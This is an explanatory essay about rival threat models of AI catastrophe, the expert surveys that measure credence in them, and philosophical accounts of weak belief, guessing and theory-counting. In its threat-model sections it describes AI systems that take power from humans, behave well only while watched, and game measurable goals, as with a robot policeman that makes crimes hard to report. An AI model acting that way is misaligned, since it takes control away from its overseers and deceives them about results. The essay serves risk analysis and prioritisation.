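# Acting on the leading theory of AI catastrophe when no theory has majority credence

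## The rival threat models and how experts divide their credence

Researchers who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some expect AI systems to escape human control and take power. Others expect a small group of people to use AI to rule everyone else, or expect someone to release an AI-designed virus before either happens. A researcher may take all of these accounts seriously but think even the most likely one has less than a 50% chance of being right. That makes it hard to decide how to use her one career or budget.

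A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A threat model describes how advanced AI would lead to a catastrophe, including who or what would cause it. The leading threat model has a plurality of the credence, meaning more than any single rival, but it may lack a majority, meaning more than half.

Dividing credence into shares makes sense only if the possibilities form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Threat models often don't, because more than one could be true, or none. A sensible person's credences in them therefore need not add up to 1, just as their credences in rain tomorrow and wind tomorrow might add up to 1.4.

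### The threat models

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend take control from humans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into steps: some systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential), some of those systems develop goals that conflict with human goals, they seek power to achieve those goals, and humans permanently lose power. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains, power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with nearly any unintended aim would have a reason to gather them.

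The sudden version of this story comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which one system goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and nobody can stop it. The slower versions come from Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* retells in plain terms. In one, many AI systems behave well because good behaviour keeps them in use, until some shock removes that incentive and they all stop behaving well at once. In the other, AI systems keep getting better at achieving what people can measure, but not what people want. For example, a robot policeman told to cut the crime rate makes it hard to report crimes. Society loses control while the indicators look fine.

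Gradual disempowerment goes a step further and requires no AI system with a plan. Humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues named the idea, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their core claim that the risk may come from many societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction between decisive risks, which arrive in one abrupt event, and accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms. Gradual disempowerment differs little from Christiano's story about measurable goals, and two researchers could easily classify the same future differently.

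In a power seizure, a small group of people uses AI to take lasting, unaccountable control, and the AI may work exactly as its makers intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that whoever controls a system more capable than any human holds an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much.

In a misuse attack, people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* singles out these two as near-term concerns because AI's skills lie in software, the possible damage is high, and the barriers to getting such weapons are falling. It defines misuse to include every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI, so a power seizure would count too.

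An AI-related war is a war between human states that would not have happened without AI. The usual reference is Allan Dafoe's 2018 work on AI governance. A country that gets a decisive military AI first might press its advantage, its rivals might attack before it does, or AI might weaken the nuclear deterrence that now keeps both sides cautious.

One more view competes with the whole list. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which will spread over decades and bring risks that societies can handle with familiar tools. Plenty of experts lean this way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what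 worried them most about AI, and according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the answers suggest that an existential threat is not their main concern. (A person's top worry may be the most immediate one and not the worst, so this is weak evidence about probabilities.)

### The survey of August 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The five named scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, Christiano's influence-seeking systems, his systems with easy-to-measure goals, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse outside such a war. A sixth option covered everything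 else.

None of the five scenarios clearly led the others, with median probabilities between 10 and 12.5 per cent. The median for "other" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the five and 25 per cent for "other". It is odd that "other" ranked highest, especially since, according to the free-text comments, most of the futures respondents had in mind for it had no public write-up.

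Individual respondents held strong opinions, even though the averages were flat. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three of the options 10 per cent or less. Yet the median respondent rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

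The six medians, five of 10 to 12.5 per cent and one of 20, add up to between 70 and 82.5 per cent. The total can fall short of 100 without any error because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. But this means that nobody holds the set of opinions the medians form together, so it is a mistake to read them as the view of "the typical researcher".

The survey has other limits. Its scenarios were not mutually exclusive, as the three researchers acknowledged: a misaligned system could provoke a war, and a war could hand power to a misaligned system. There was no separate option for power seizure. Astral Codex Ten describes the misuse option as ranging from terrorists with bioweapons to a permanent dictatorship, two threat models that call for very different defences. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was broad enough to cover a disaster that better use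 of AI would have prevented, but it is unclear whether respondents read it that way. All of the respondents also worked in a field that people mostly join because they are already worried about AI.

The survey also predates ChatGPT and the term "gradual disempowerment". Opinions were already shifting, as 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. The results therefore show that specialists once spread their credence widely, but not how they divide it now.

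### What later surveys measured

No replacement has been found. Several surveys between 2023 and 2026 came close, but each left out something needed to show how experts divide their credence.

The largest effort to compare AI risks is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from late 2025, when 272 experts assessed 24 categories of risk. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts on average gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from the centralisation of power and about 17 per cent from misalignment.

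The categories overlap by design, so the results can't be read as a ranking of separate threat models. The top entry, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm through misuse, misalignment and accident, and so includes parts of several rivals. Eighteen of the 24 categories got 10 per cent or more, which adds up to at least 180 per cent. The threshold for catastrophe is also low, at a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, and the horizon is five years. Even the order is uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 per cent) and centralised power (12.1 to 24.8 per cent) overlap.

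In one question that resembled a vote, Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Many of the same difficulties affect the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey on US national security in which 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. Rankings show the order of people's worries but not how much more one threat worries them than another.

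The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, used a much more demanding threshold in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute's median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if progress is slow. But the published ranking of causes concerns a far smaller event, with 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. Errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks came first, followed by military systems, with transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation lower down. This ranking does not carry over to human extinction, because transport accidents can kill 50 people but nobody proposes them as a way humanity could end.

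*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers that 59 specialists in existential risk gave before a summit in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. On individual risks, the organisers asked which ones the community should give more or fewer resources. Most respondents wanted more resources to go to the risk of human takeover with the help of AI, but this does not show that most thought it the likeliest catastrophe. One respondent explained that the answers were mainly about which issues seemed most neglected. A commenter also objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of views, and had given them memos arguing that takeover risk should be a priority.

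### How likely, and of which kind

Much of the public argument is about p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The 2020 survey asked researchers which kind of catastrophe they would expect if one happened. Two people can agree on that and disagree completely about how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers in the same survey, asked separately for the overall probability, gave answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent, with a median of about 10.

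A person's p(doom) isn't enough to tell which threat model they consider most likely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts his at 10 to 25 per cent, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes includes intentional misuse; other people's figures may include it or not. The 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used three wordings and showed each participant one. One wording concerned only catastrophes from a human inability to control AI. Another concerned AI advances in general, and the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specified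 no mechanism. That is a fair objection to using the answers to choose between threat models. The normal-technology view is also mostly about the overall probability of catastrophe. Someone who holds it thinks any catastrophe is unlikely, and may have no opinion about which kind is the least unlikely.

An invented example makes the difference concrete, and it will serve for comparing rules of choice later on. Suppose that a researcher's credences, conditional on an AI catastrophe, are these:

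| Threat model | Credence |
|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 40 per cent |
| Power seizure | 35 per cent |
| Misuse attack | 25 per cent |

These numbers don't come from a survey. They give misaligned takeover a narrow plurality but not a majority. The example treats the three scenarios as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, which simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out war, gradual disempowerment and the "other" scenarios that rated highly in 2020.

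If a researcher puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and is 40 per cent sure that a catastrophe would be a misaligned takeover, her overall probability of a takeover is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 per cent. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and is 80 per cent sure that it would be a takeover, has an overall probability of 0.8 per cent. She thinks a takeover is five times as likely as he does, even though he is twice as confident that a catastrophe would take that form.

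### One divided mind, or several camps

Average credences don't show whether experts are individually unsure or disagree with one another. If a hundred researchers all held the credences in the table, a survey would report averages of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. It would report the same averages for a hundred researchers of whom 40 were certain of misaligned takeover, 35 of power seizure and 25 of a misuse attack. Each researcher in the first group has to decide what to do while unsure. Those in the second group are all certain, and the difficulty falls on whoever must divide money between people who think one another wrong.

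Forecasting surveys on other questions show how much one expert's uncertainty can differ from the disagreement between experts. In the discussion of the February 2026 survey, a commenter reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had an 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence that ran from 2027 to 2195. The middle half of that survey's respondents put their median year for human-level AI between 2031 and 2036. The two questions differ, but most of the contrast arises because the first range is the spread of one person's beliefs and the second is the spread of many people's best guesses. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting both for this reason. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made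 up roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts.

There is less evidence on whether experts form camps over threat models. Field found two opposed clusters of belief, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, but these differ over whether to worry, not over which catastrophe to expect. The 2020 survey allows a rough check on whether experts form camps over the kind of catastrophe. On average, answers differed from the mean by between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The difference would have been zero if all respondents had given the same credences, and about 28 points if they had formed six equal camps, each certain of one option.

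So the specialists of 2020 were somewhere between the two imagined groups. The published summary omits the most useful figure, which is how many respondents gave no scenario a majority of their credence. A respondent who put 70 per cent on a single scenario had a majority theory and could act on it. Respondents who spread their credence more thinly face the problem of whether to act on a theory that has only a plurality. So does any funder who takes the whole group's opinions seriously, even if every person in the group is sure of their own favourite.

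## Whether a theory below fifty per cent can be believed

The researcher in the running example gives misaligned takeover a credence of 40 per cent, ahead of power seizure at 35 and misuse attack at 25. Suppose a colleague asks her which kind of AI catastrophe she believes would happen if one did. She might naturally answer "a takeover", even though her own credences give that answer a 60 per cent chance of being wrong.

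On one standard account of belief, a theory with a credence below 50 per cent can't rationally be believed. The Lockean thesis, named after the philosopher John Locke, holds that a person may rationally believe a claim if and only if her credence in it is high enough. Philosophers disagree about how high that is, but they usually require more than one half. If exactly 50 per cent were enough, someone about to toss a fair coin could rationally believe that it will land heads and also believe that it won't.

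The thesis still allows the researcher in the running example to hold inconsistent beliefs. She is 60 per cent confident that the catastrophe would not be a takeover, 65 per cent confident that it would not be a power seizure, and 75 per cent confident that it would not be a misuse attack. With a threshold of one half, she may believe all three denials, although the example assumes that one of the three scenarios must be true. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 has the same structure. Each of 100 tickets is 99 per cent likely to lose, but one of them must win. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent removes the inconsistency for the researcher, who may then deny only the misuse attack, but a large enough lottery recreates it for any threshold short of certainty.

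### The case for weak belief

In 2016 John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued that belief is weak, meaning that it takes much less evidence than philosophers had supposed. They start from the fact that people can say "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" without sounding contradictory. If "think" and "believe" mean the same thing, then people can also reasonably believe things they are far from sure of. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, supports the claim that the two words mean the same thing by pointing out that it sounds strange to say you think it's raining but don't believe it is, though not to say you think it's raining but don't feel sure it is.

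Holguín then asks how weak belief can get. In a lottery with 100 tickets, A holds 48 and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "I think A will win" sounds reasonable, even though A will probably lose. It still sounds reasonable if A holds only 10 tickets out of 1,000 and 990 other people hold one each, which leaves A with a 1 per cent chance. Holguín concludes that no credence above zero is too low for belief, so long as each rival answer is even less likely.

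A sceptic could reply that "Who do you think will win?" assumes you think somebody will, so people may answer "A" just to be polite. But people don't accept the assumption in every such question. When asked who they are *sure* will win, they say "no one". It also seems fine to say "I don't know" in the 48-ticket lottery, which might suggest that naming A is a mistake. Holguín answers that "I don't know" would be fine even if A held 99 of the 100 tickets, and nobody would conclude from this that thinking A will win is irrational in that case.

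On Holguín's account, a belief is an answer to a question, and a person can rationally give different answers to different questions about the same thing. His example is a horse race with chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, so his verdicts apply directly to the running example. The researcher may think the catastrophe would be a takeover when the question is which of the three would happen. She may also think it wouldn't be a takeover when the question is only whether it would be one, because the other two have a combined chance of 60 per cent. She would contradict herself only if she gave both answers to the same question.

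This makes belief in a theory depend on the credences of its rivals as well as on its own. Suppose new evidence moves the researcher to 45 per cent for takeover, 50 for power seizure and 5 for misuse attack. She is more confident of a takeover than before, but she may no longer believe in it, because she now gives power seizure a higher credence. No fixed threshold can produce this result, since a threshold that permits belief at 40 per cent must also permit it at 45.

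She also doesn't have to name a single scenario. In Holguín's final theory, her answer may include any number of scenarios, as long as each one she includes is more likely than every one she leaves out. If her credences are 40 per cent in takeover, 35 per cent in power seizure and 25 per cent in a misuse attack, she may think "takeover", "takeover or power seizure", or "one of the three". She may not think "takeover or misuse attack", because that leaves out power seizure, which is more likely than a misuse attack. Holguín holds that her credences don't settle which of the permitted answers she believes, and that she chooses one much as someone guessing a coin toss chooses heads or tails.

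### A formula for the best guess

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) explain these patterns as a compromise between two aims. A guesser wants to be both right and informative, but the safest answers are the least informative. In the running example, "some kind of catastrophe" can't be wrong, but it doesn't answer the question of which kind.

Their model starts with a question Q, treated as a partition into complete answers. A false guess is worth nothing. A true guess p is worth J raised to the power Q_p, where Q_p is the share of the complete answers that p rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values a specific answer. The expected value of the guess is therefore

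P(p) × J^(Q_p),

where P(p) is her credence that p is true. The best guess is the one with the highest expected value. When J is 1, specificity counts for nothing and the safest guess wins. As J grows, it becomes worth taking more risk of error for the sake of a sharper answer.

"Misaligned takeover" rules out two answers of three, "takeover or power seizure" rules out one, and "any of the three" rules out none. The table gives the resulting expected values at three settings of J:

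| Guess | P(p) | Q_p | J = 2 | J = 4 | J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 0.40 | 2/3 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.86 |
| Takeover or power seizure | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows where the best guess changes. "Takeover" beats "takeover or power seizure" when 0.40 × J^(2/3) is greater than 0.75 × J^(1/3). Dividing both sides by 0.40 × J^(1/3) leaves J^(1/3) > 1.875, so J must exceed about 6.6. "Takeover or power seizure" beats "any of the three" when 0.75 × J^(1/3) is greater than 1, so J must exceed about 2.4. The best guess is therefore "takeover or power seizure" when J is between about 2.4 and 6.6.

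When J is 6.6, correctly naming takeover is worth about 3.5 times as much as correctly saying that the catastrophe would be one of the three. The researcher has to value precision at least that highly before the leading threat model alone becomes her best guess.

The theory doesn't specify how highly she should value informativeness. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any J of 1 or more, and they deny that practical stakes straightforwardly determine it. If someone threatens to punch you unless you guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you'll name a number without forming an opinion about how many there are. They think people tend to choose a J that makes their guess stand out from the alternatives, as measured by the ratio of its expected value to that of its best rival. In the running example, the highest ratio that "takeover" can reach is 1.14, against 1.15 for "takeover or power seizure"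 and 1.33 for "any of the three". This measure therefore slightly favours not taking a side, which fits the intuition that a lead of five points is thin.

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts that guessing trades accuracy against specificity but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure specificity. With J set to 4, their formula makes a guesser indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails" for a fair coin, but for a fair six-sided die it makes her prefer guesses that name exactly four faces. Skipper finds this odd, because a guesser who is neutral about risk should have no preference in either case. Their formula also makes the choice between two guesses depend on how many rival answers share the remaining credence. For example, splitting "misuse attack" into two answers would raise the threshold for "takeover" from 6.6 to about 12.4, even though the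 credence in takeover stayed the same.

Skipper replaces the share of answers ruled out with a logarithm, log(n/k), where n is the number of complete answers and k is the number that the guess leaves open. A guesser who is neutral about risk then ranks guesses by the average credence of the answers they include. Those averages are 40 per cent for "takeover", 37.5 for "takeover or power seizure" and 33.3 for all three, so she would name takeover alone. Both formulas permit each of the three guesses for some value of J, but Skipper's makes naming the favourite look like the neutral choice, while Dorst and Mandelkern's requires a fairly strong preference for precision to reach the same guess.

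### Experiments on guessing

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, compared theories of this kind with what people do. Quillien (2025) describes the task in *Experimenting With Guesses*. Participants looked at a box of coloured balls, for example six red, four green, one blue and one yellow, and guessed which colour would come out if someone drew a ball at random. They clicked buttons to make their guess, which could include anything from one colour to all four.

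When the box held three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four colours. When it held nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the dominant colour. When the split was 6-3-2-1, about half named one colour and half named two. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory fitted these results fairly well.

The three researchers also proposed a rival theory, that a guess is a compressed message about a whole set of probabilities. "Red or green" means that red and green are both more likely than the other colours, and a guess is good if its message is close to the truth. The two theories mostly predict the same answers, but they differ for a box with a 5-3-3-1 split. The compromise theory predicts that most people will name two colours. The compression theory predicts that they will name one or three, because naming two would wrongly suggest that one of the tied colours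 was more likely than the other. Most participants named one or three.

That box is the most relevant to a researcher who gives no theory more than fifty per cent, because its leading colour made up only 42 per cent of the balls. Naming that colour alone was still one of the two common responses. People are evidently willing to choose the likeliest answer even when it is probably wrong, at least when asked to guess.

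The experiment does not show that participants believed their guesses, because they were told to guess. They could also count the balls, whereas nobody can count the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The results support a theory of guessing, but the claim that beliefs are guesses still rests mainly on evidence from ordinary speech. Dorst and Mandelkern separate the two, calling improbable belief controversial but saying that improbable guessing shouldn't be.

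### Objections to weak belief

Jennifer Nagel and Timothy Williamson both suggest that "I think" often doesn't report a belief. A person who says "I think the shop is open" may be using "I think" to hedge a claim about the shop. If so, the fact that "I think A will win" sounds fine is little evidence of what the speaker believes. Holguín replies that the phrase makes a good hedge precisely because thinking something requires so little evidence. Pearson answers more directly in *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* that "John thinks horse A will win" sounds equally fine, and the person saying it isn't hedging on John's behalf.

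Sarah Moss defends a much stronger notion of belief, on which thinking that something is true means having a credence of 1 in it. She holds that people often speak loosely, treating a credence near enough to 1 as if it were 1, much as they say "three o'clock" at two minutes to three. To cover the lottery cases, "near enough" would have to include 48 per cent, and even 1 per cent. Holguín objects that what counts as near enough would also have to vary between claims. Even then it would be a threshold, so it could not explain why the researcher may believe in a takeover at 40 per cent but not at 45 per cent when power seizure is at 50 per cent.

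Pearson's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose Alice and Bob roll a fair six-sided die, and Alice wins on 1 to 4 and Bob on 5 or 6. It's reasonable to think that Alice will win. It also seems reasonable to think that if the die lands above 3, Bob will win, since he wins on two of those three numbers. But together these beliefs imply that the die won't land above 3, and nobody should think that about a fair die. This is a problem for defenders of weak belief, who want people to be able to believe what follows from their beliefs.

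Pearson argues against the obvious defence, that the two beliefs answer different questions, by pointing out that people happily assert both together and need to combine conditional beliefs with other beliefs to reason. If the beliefs belonged to separate questions, nobody could draw a conclusion from the pair. Another repair lets a person believe "if X, then Y" whenever Y is the best guess supposing X is true. That permits both beliefs about the die, but it gives up the principle that people may believe what follows from their beliefs. Pearson doesn't claim to have proved that no repair is possible, and suggests it may help to distinguish beliefs that are reasonable individually from beliefs that are reasonable together.

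The same trouble can arise with threat models. Suppose the researcher thinks fast and slow AI progress equally likely, and divides her credences like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Threat model | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 19 per cent | 21 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Power seizure | 28 per cent | 7 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Misuse attack | 3 per cent | 22 per cent | 25 per cent |

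Suppose someone's best guess is a takeover overall, but a power seizure if progress is fast and a misuse attack if it is slow. Reasoning from the last two beliefs, she would conclude that the catastrophe won't be a takeover either way, which contradicts her overall best guess. Each belief is a reasonable answer to its own question, but she would go wrong by combining them in one chain of reasoning as if they were established facts. People who plan research do that kind of reasoning all the time.

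### From belief to plans

Suppose the defenders of weak belief are right, and the researcher may believe that an AI catastrophe would be a misaligned takeover. Holguín himself says that it takes less evidence to think something than to use it as a premise in deliberation, that is, to ignore the chance that it is false when deciding what to do. Someone who holds one of 100 lottery tickets can reasonably think that she will lose, but she would be foolish to take this for granted when deciding whether to sell the ticket for a penny.

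The researcher could similarly be offered the chance to support, at almost no cost, a measure that would prevent many misuse attacks. If she used "the catastrophe would be a takeover" as a premise, she would think the measure worthless and turn it down. That would be a mistake, because she gives a misuse attack one chance in four. She also shouldn't accept an even-money bet on takeover, because with a credence of 40 per cent she would expect to lose 20 cents for every dollar staked.

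A weak belief can still be useful in planning. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people use a guess to decide where to think harder, because nobody can plan for every possibility in detail. If you guess that a friend will go to law school at Yale, you might start looking at apartments in New Haven, but you wouldn't sign a lease. The researcher might likewise work out in detail how a takeover would unfold and what would stop it, while remembering that she gives takeover only 40 per cent credence. Dorst and Mandelkern's poker example suggests that the guess shouldn't be too narrow. Weak players often decide that an opponent has one particular hand and bet accordingly, while good players consider a range.

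People easily mistake a good guess for a good bet. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned that many. The second group gave the higher average estimate, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Dorst and Mandelkern think people make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because they rate how good an answer is as a guess instead of how probable it is. In other experiments, people also bet on the more detailed, less probable option. A threat model is a detailed story too, so a researcher who finds one compelling has reason to check whether she is responding to its probability or its precision.

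Whether belief is weak or requires something close to certainty makes little difference to planning. If belief is weak, the researcher may believe in a takeover at 40 per cent, but that belief isn't strong enough to serve as a premise. If belief requires near certainty, it could serve as a premise, but she isn't entitled to it at 40 per cent. Two funders with her credences might disagree about whether they "believe" in a takeover, one naming it as the most likely outcome and the other declining to guess. Holguín's account implies that both are rational and that neither should accept a bet on a takeover that the other would refuse.

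## How the way theories are counted decides which one leads

The researcher in the running example gives misaligned takeover a credence of 40 per cent, the highest on her list. Suppose a colleague points out that a takeover could be sudden or gradual, so she splits the entry in two, giving 22 per cent to sudden takeover and 18 per cent to gradual takeover. She has learned nothing new about AI and still gives takeover 40 per cent overall, but power seizure, at 35 per cent, is now the top entry on her list.

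The exact split hardly matters. As long as each form of takeover gets more than 5 of the 40 points, neither can reach 35. The colleague could also keep splitting, or start merging, and put any of the three threat models on top:

| How she lists the catastrophes | Credences (per cent) | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, power seizure, misuse attack | 40, 35, 25 | Takeover |
| Sudden takeover, gradual takeover, power seizure, misuse attack | 22, 18, 35, 25 | Power seizure |
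| The same, with seizure by a government and seizure by a company listed separately | 22, 18, 20, 15, 25 | Misuse attack |
| Takeover, all human misuse | 40, 60 | Human misuse |

The last row uses the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition of misuse, which includes power seizures. Counting them together also gives the researcher a majority theory, which she didn't have before. So whether someone has a majority theory depends partly on how broadly they define each theory.

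On Holguín's account of belief this is harmless, because each list goes with a different question and she may answer each question differently. But she has only one budget, so she can't follow both lists by spending all of it on preventing takeover and all of it on preventing power seizure.

### The 2020 survey, counted again

The August 2020 survey shows a strong favourite only when the forms of misaligned takeover are counted together. None of the five named scenarios had a median above 12.5 per cent. But three of them were forms of misaligned takeover: the single hostile superintelligence, the influence-seeking systems, and the systems with easy-to-measure goals. Respondents' median total for those three was 50 per cent, so at least half of the respondents gave takeover as a whole half or more of their credence.

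The medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5 per cent, but the median of respondents' totals for the three is 50. This can happen when people agree that some kind of takeover is likely but disagree about which kind. Suppose three respondents each give 50 per cent to a different scenario and 5 per cent to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 5, so the medians add up to 15, but every respondent's total is 60. Means do add up, apart from rounding. The three scenarios had means of 16, 16 and 18 per cent, and the mean total was 49.

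War and misuse together averaged 26 per cent, and "other" averaged 25. So someone who merged war with misuse but kept the three takeover scenarios separate could use the same answers to report that the leading danger was people rather than AI systems.

When the six options were counted separately, "other" had the highest mean. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to act on the leading theory, because she can't design a defence without knowing who would cause the catastrophe or how. The size of "other" also depends on how many scenarios the survey listed. At least a few of the respondents who described what they had in mind gave variations on the takeover scenarios, which broader definitions would have covered. If the researcher skips "other" and takes the option with the next-highest mean, she will act on the story about easy-to-measure goals, at 18 per cent.

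A large "other" category seems to be a reason to look for missing scenarios, or to prefer precautions that would help in many kinds of catastrophe. But doing either is a response to how unsure people are, not a case of following a theory.

### The same problem in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have argued about how to count theories because of My Favourite Theory, the rule of doing what the theory with the highest credence recommends. To apply it, you have to know when two theories are really one. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) restates a test that he and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014. Under this test, you should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they give different prescriptions.

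William MacAskill's objection compares utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most total wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off but leaves open how much. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 2 per cent credence and divides the other 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, each with a slightly different weighting. She must choose between a larger benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. All 98 versions favour the equal share. But because they might disagree about some other choice, the test counts them as separate theories. Utilitarianism therefore leads with 2 per cent, and if she follows the rule, she chooses the unequal share, which she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

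Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. It may assume that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. That principle can lead people in circles, and the running example shows how. Suppose the researcher is choosing between alignment research, limits on who controls AI, and biodefence, and that the threat models rank them like this (the rankings are invented):

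| Threat model | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 40 per cent | Alignment | Limits | Biodefence |
| Power seizure | 35 per cent | Limits | Biodefence | Alignment |
| Misuse attack | 25 per cent | Biodefence | Alignment | Limits |

If she compares two projects at a time, alignment is 65 per cent likely to be better than limits, limits are 75 per cent likely to be better than biodefence, and biodefence is 60 per cent likely to be better than alignment. She could start with alignment, pay a small fee for each switch to a project that is probably better, and end up back at alignment with less money. Philosophers call this a value pump. Gustafsson adds that the weaker principle that a theory with a minuscule credence shouldn't decide the matter produces the same circles, though less often.

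The objection may instead rest on the idea that the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together. If so, Gustafsson says, there is a right way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He also considers the complaint that the test is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight given to the worse-off. He thinks this bias may be justified, because arbitrariness is a drawback in a moral theory.

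The reply is much less convincing for threat models. A real takeover would start in a particular year with a particular system, so having versions that differ in such details doesn't make a threat model worse. Applied strictly, the test would also split threat models almost endlessly, because some defence nearly always works against one version and not another. Researchers would find the most versions of the threat models they had studied most closely, so studying a threat could make it lose the lead.

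The right way to group threat models also depends on the decision being made. A funder considering research on how to give AI systems the right goals can group sudden and gradual takeover together, but one considering an emergency system for shutting down data centres should separate them, because that system would be far more useful against sudden takeover.

A critic can also reject the 2 per cent winner without relying on either of Gustafsson's two options. Gustafsson is writing about moral theories, and he thinks any exchange rate between their values would be arbitrary. But threat models are predictions about events, so a funder can compare a million deaths in a takeover with a million deaths in a pandemic. She can then add up the harm an action would prevent across all the scenarios, and splitting one scenario in two doesn't change the total.

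### Grouping by cause, speed or remedy

There is no agreed classification of AI risks. Having one would at least make everyone count theories in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews many classifications and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One scheme has misalignment, overreliance and single points of failure, while another has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Chin's own list of six catastrophic risks splits loss of control into sudden and gradual forms, gives cyberattacks their own entry, and has no separate entry for power seizure.

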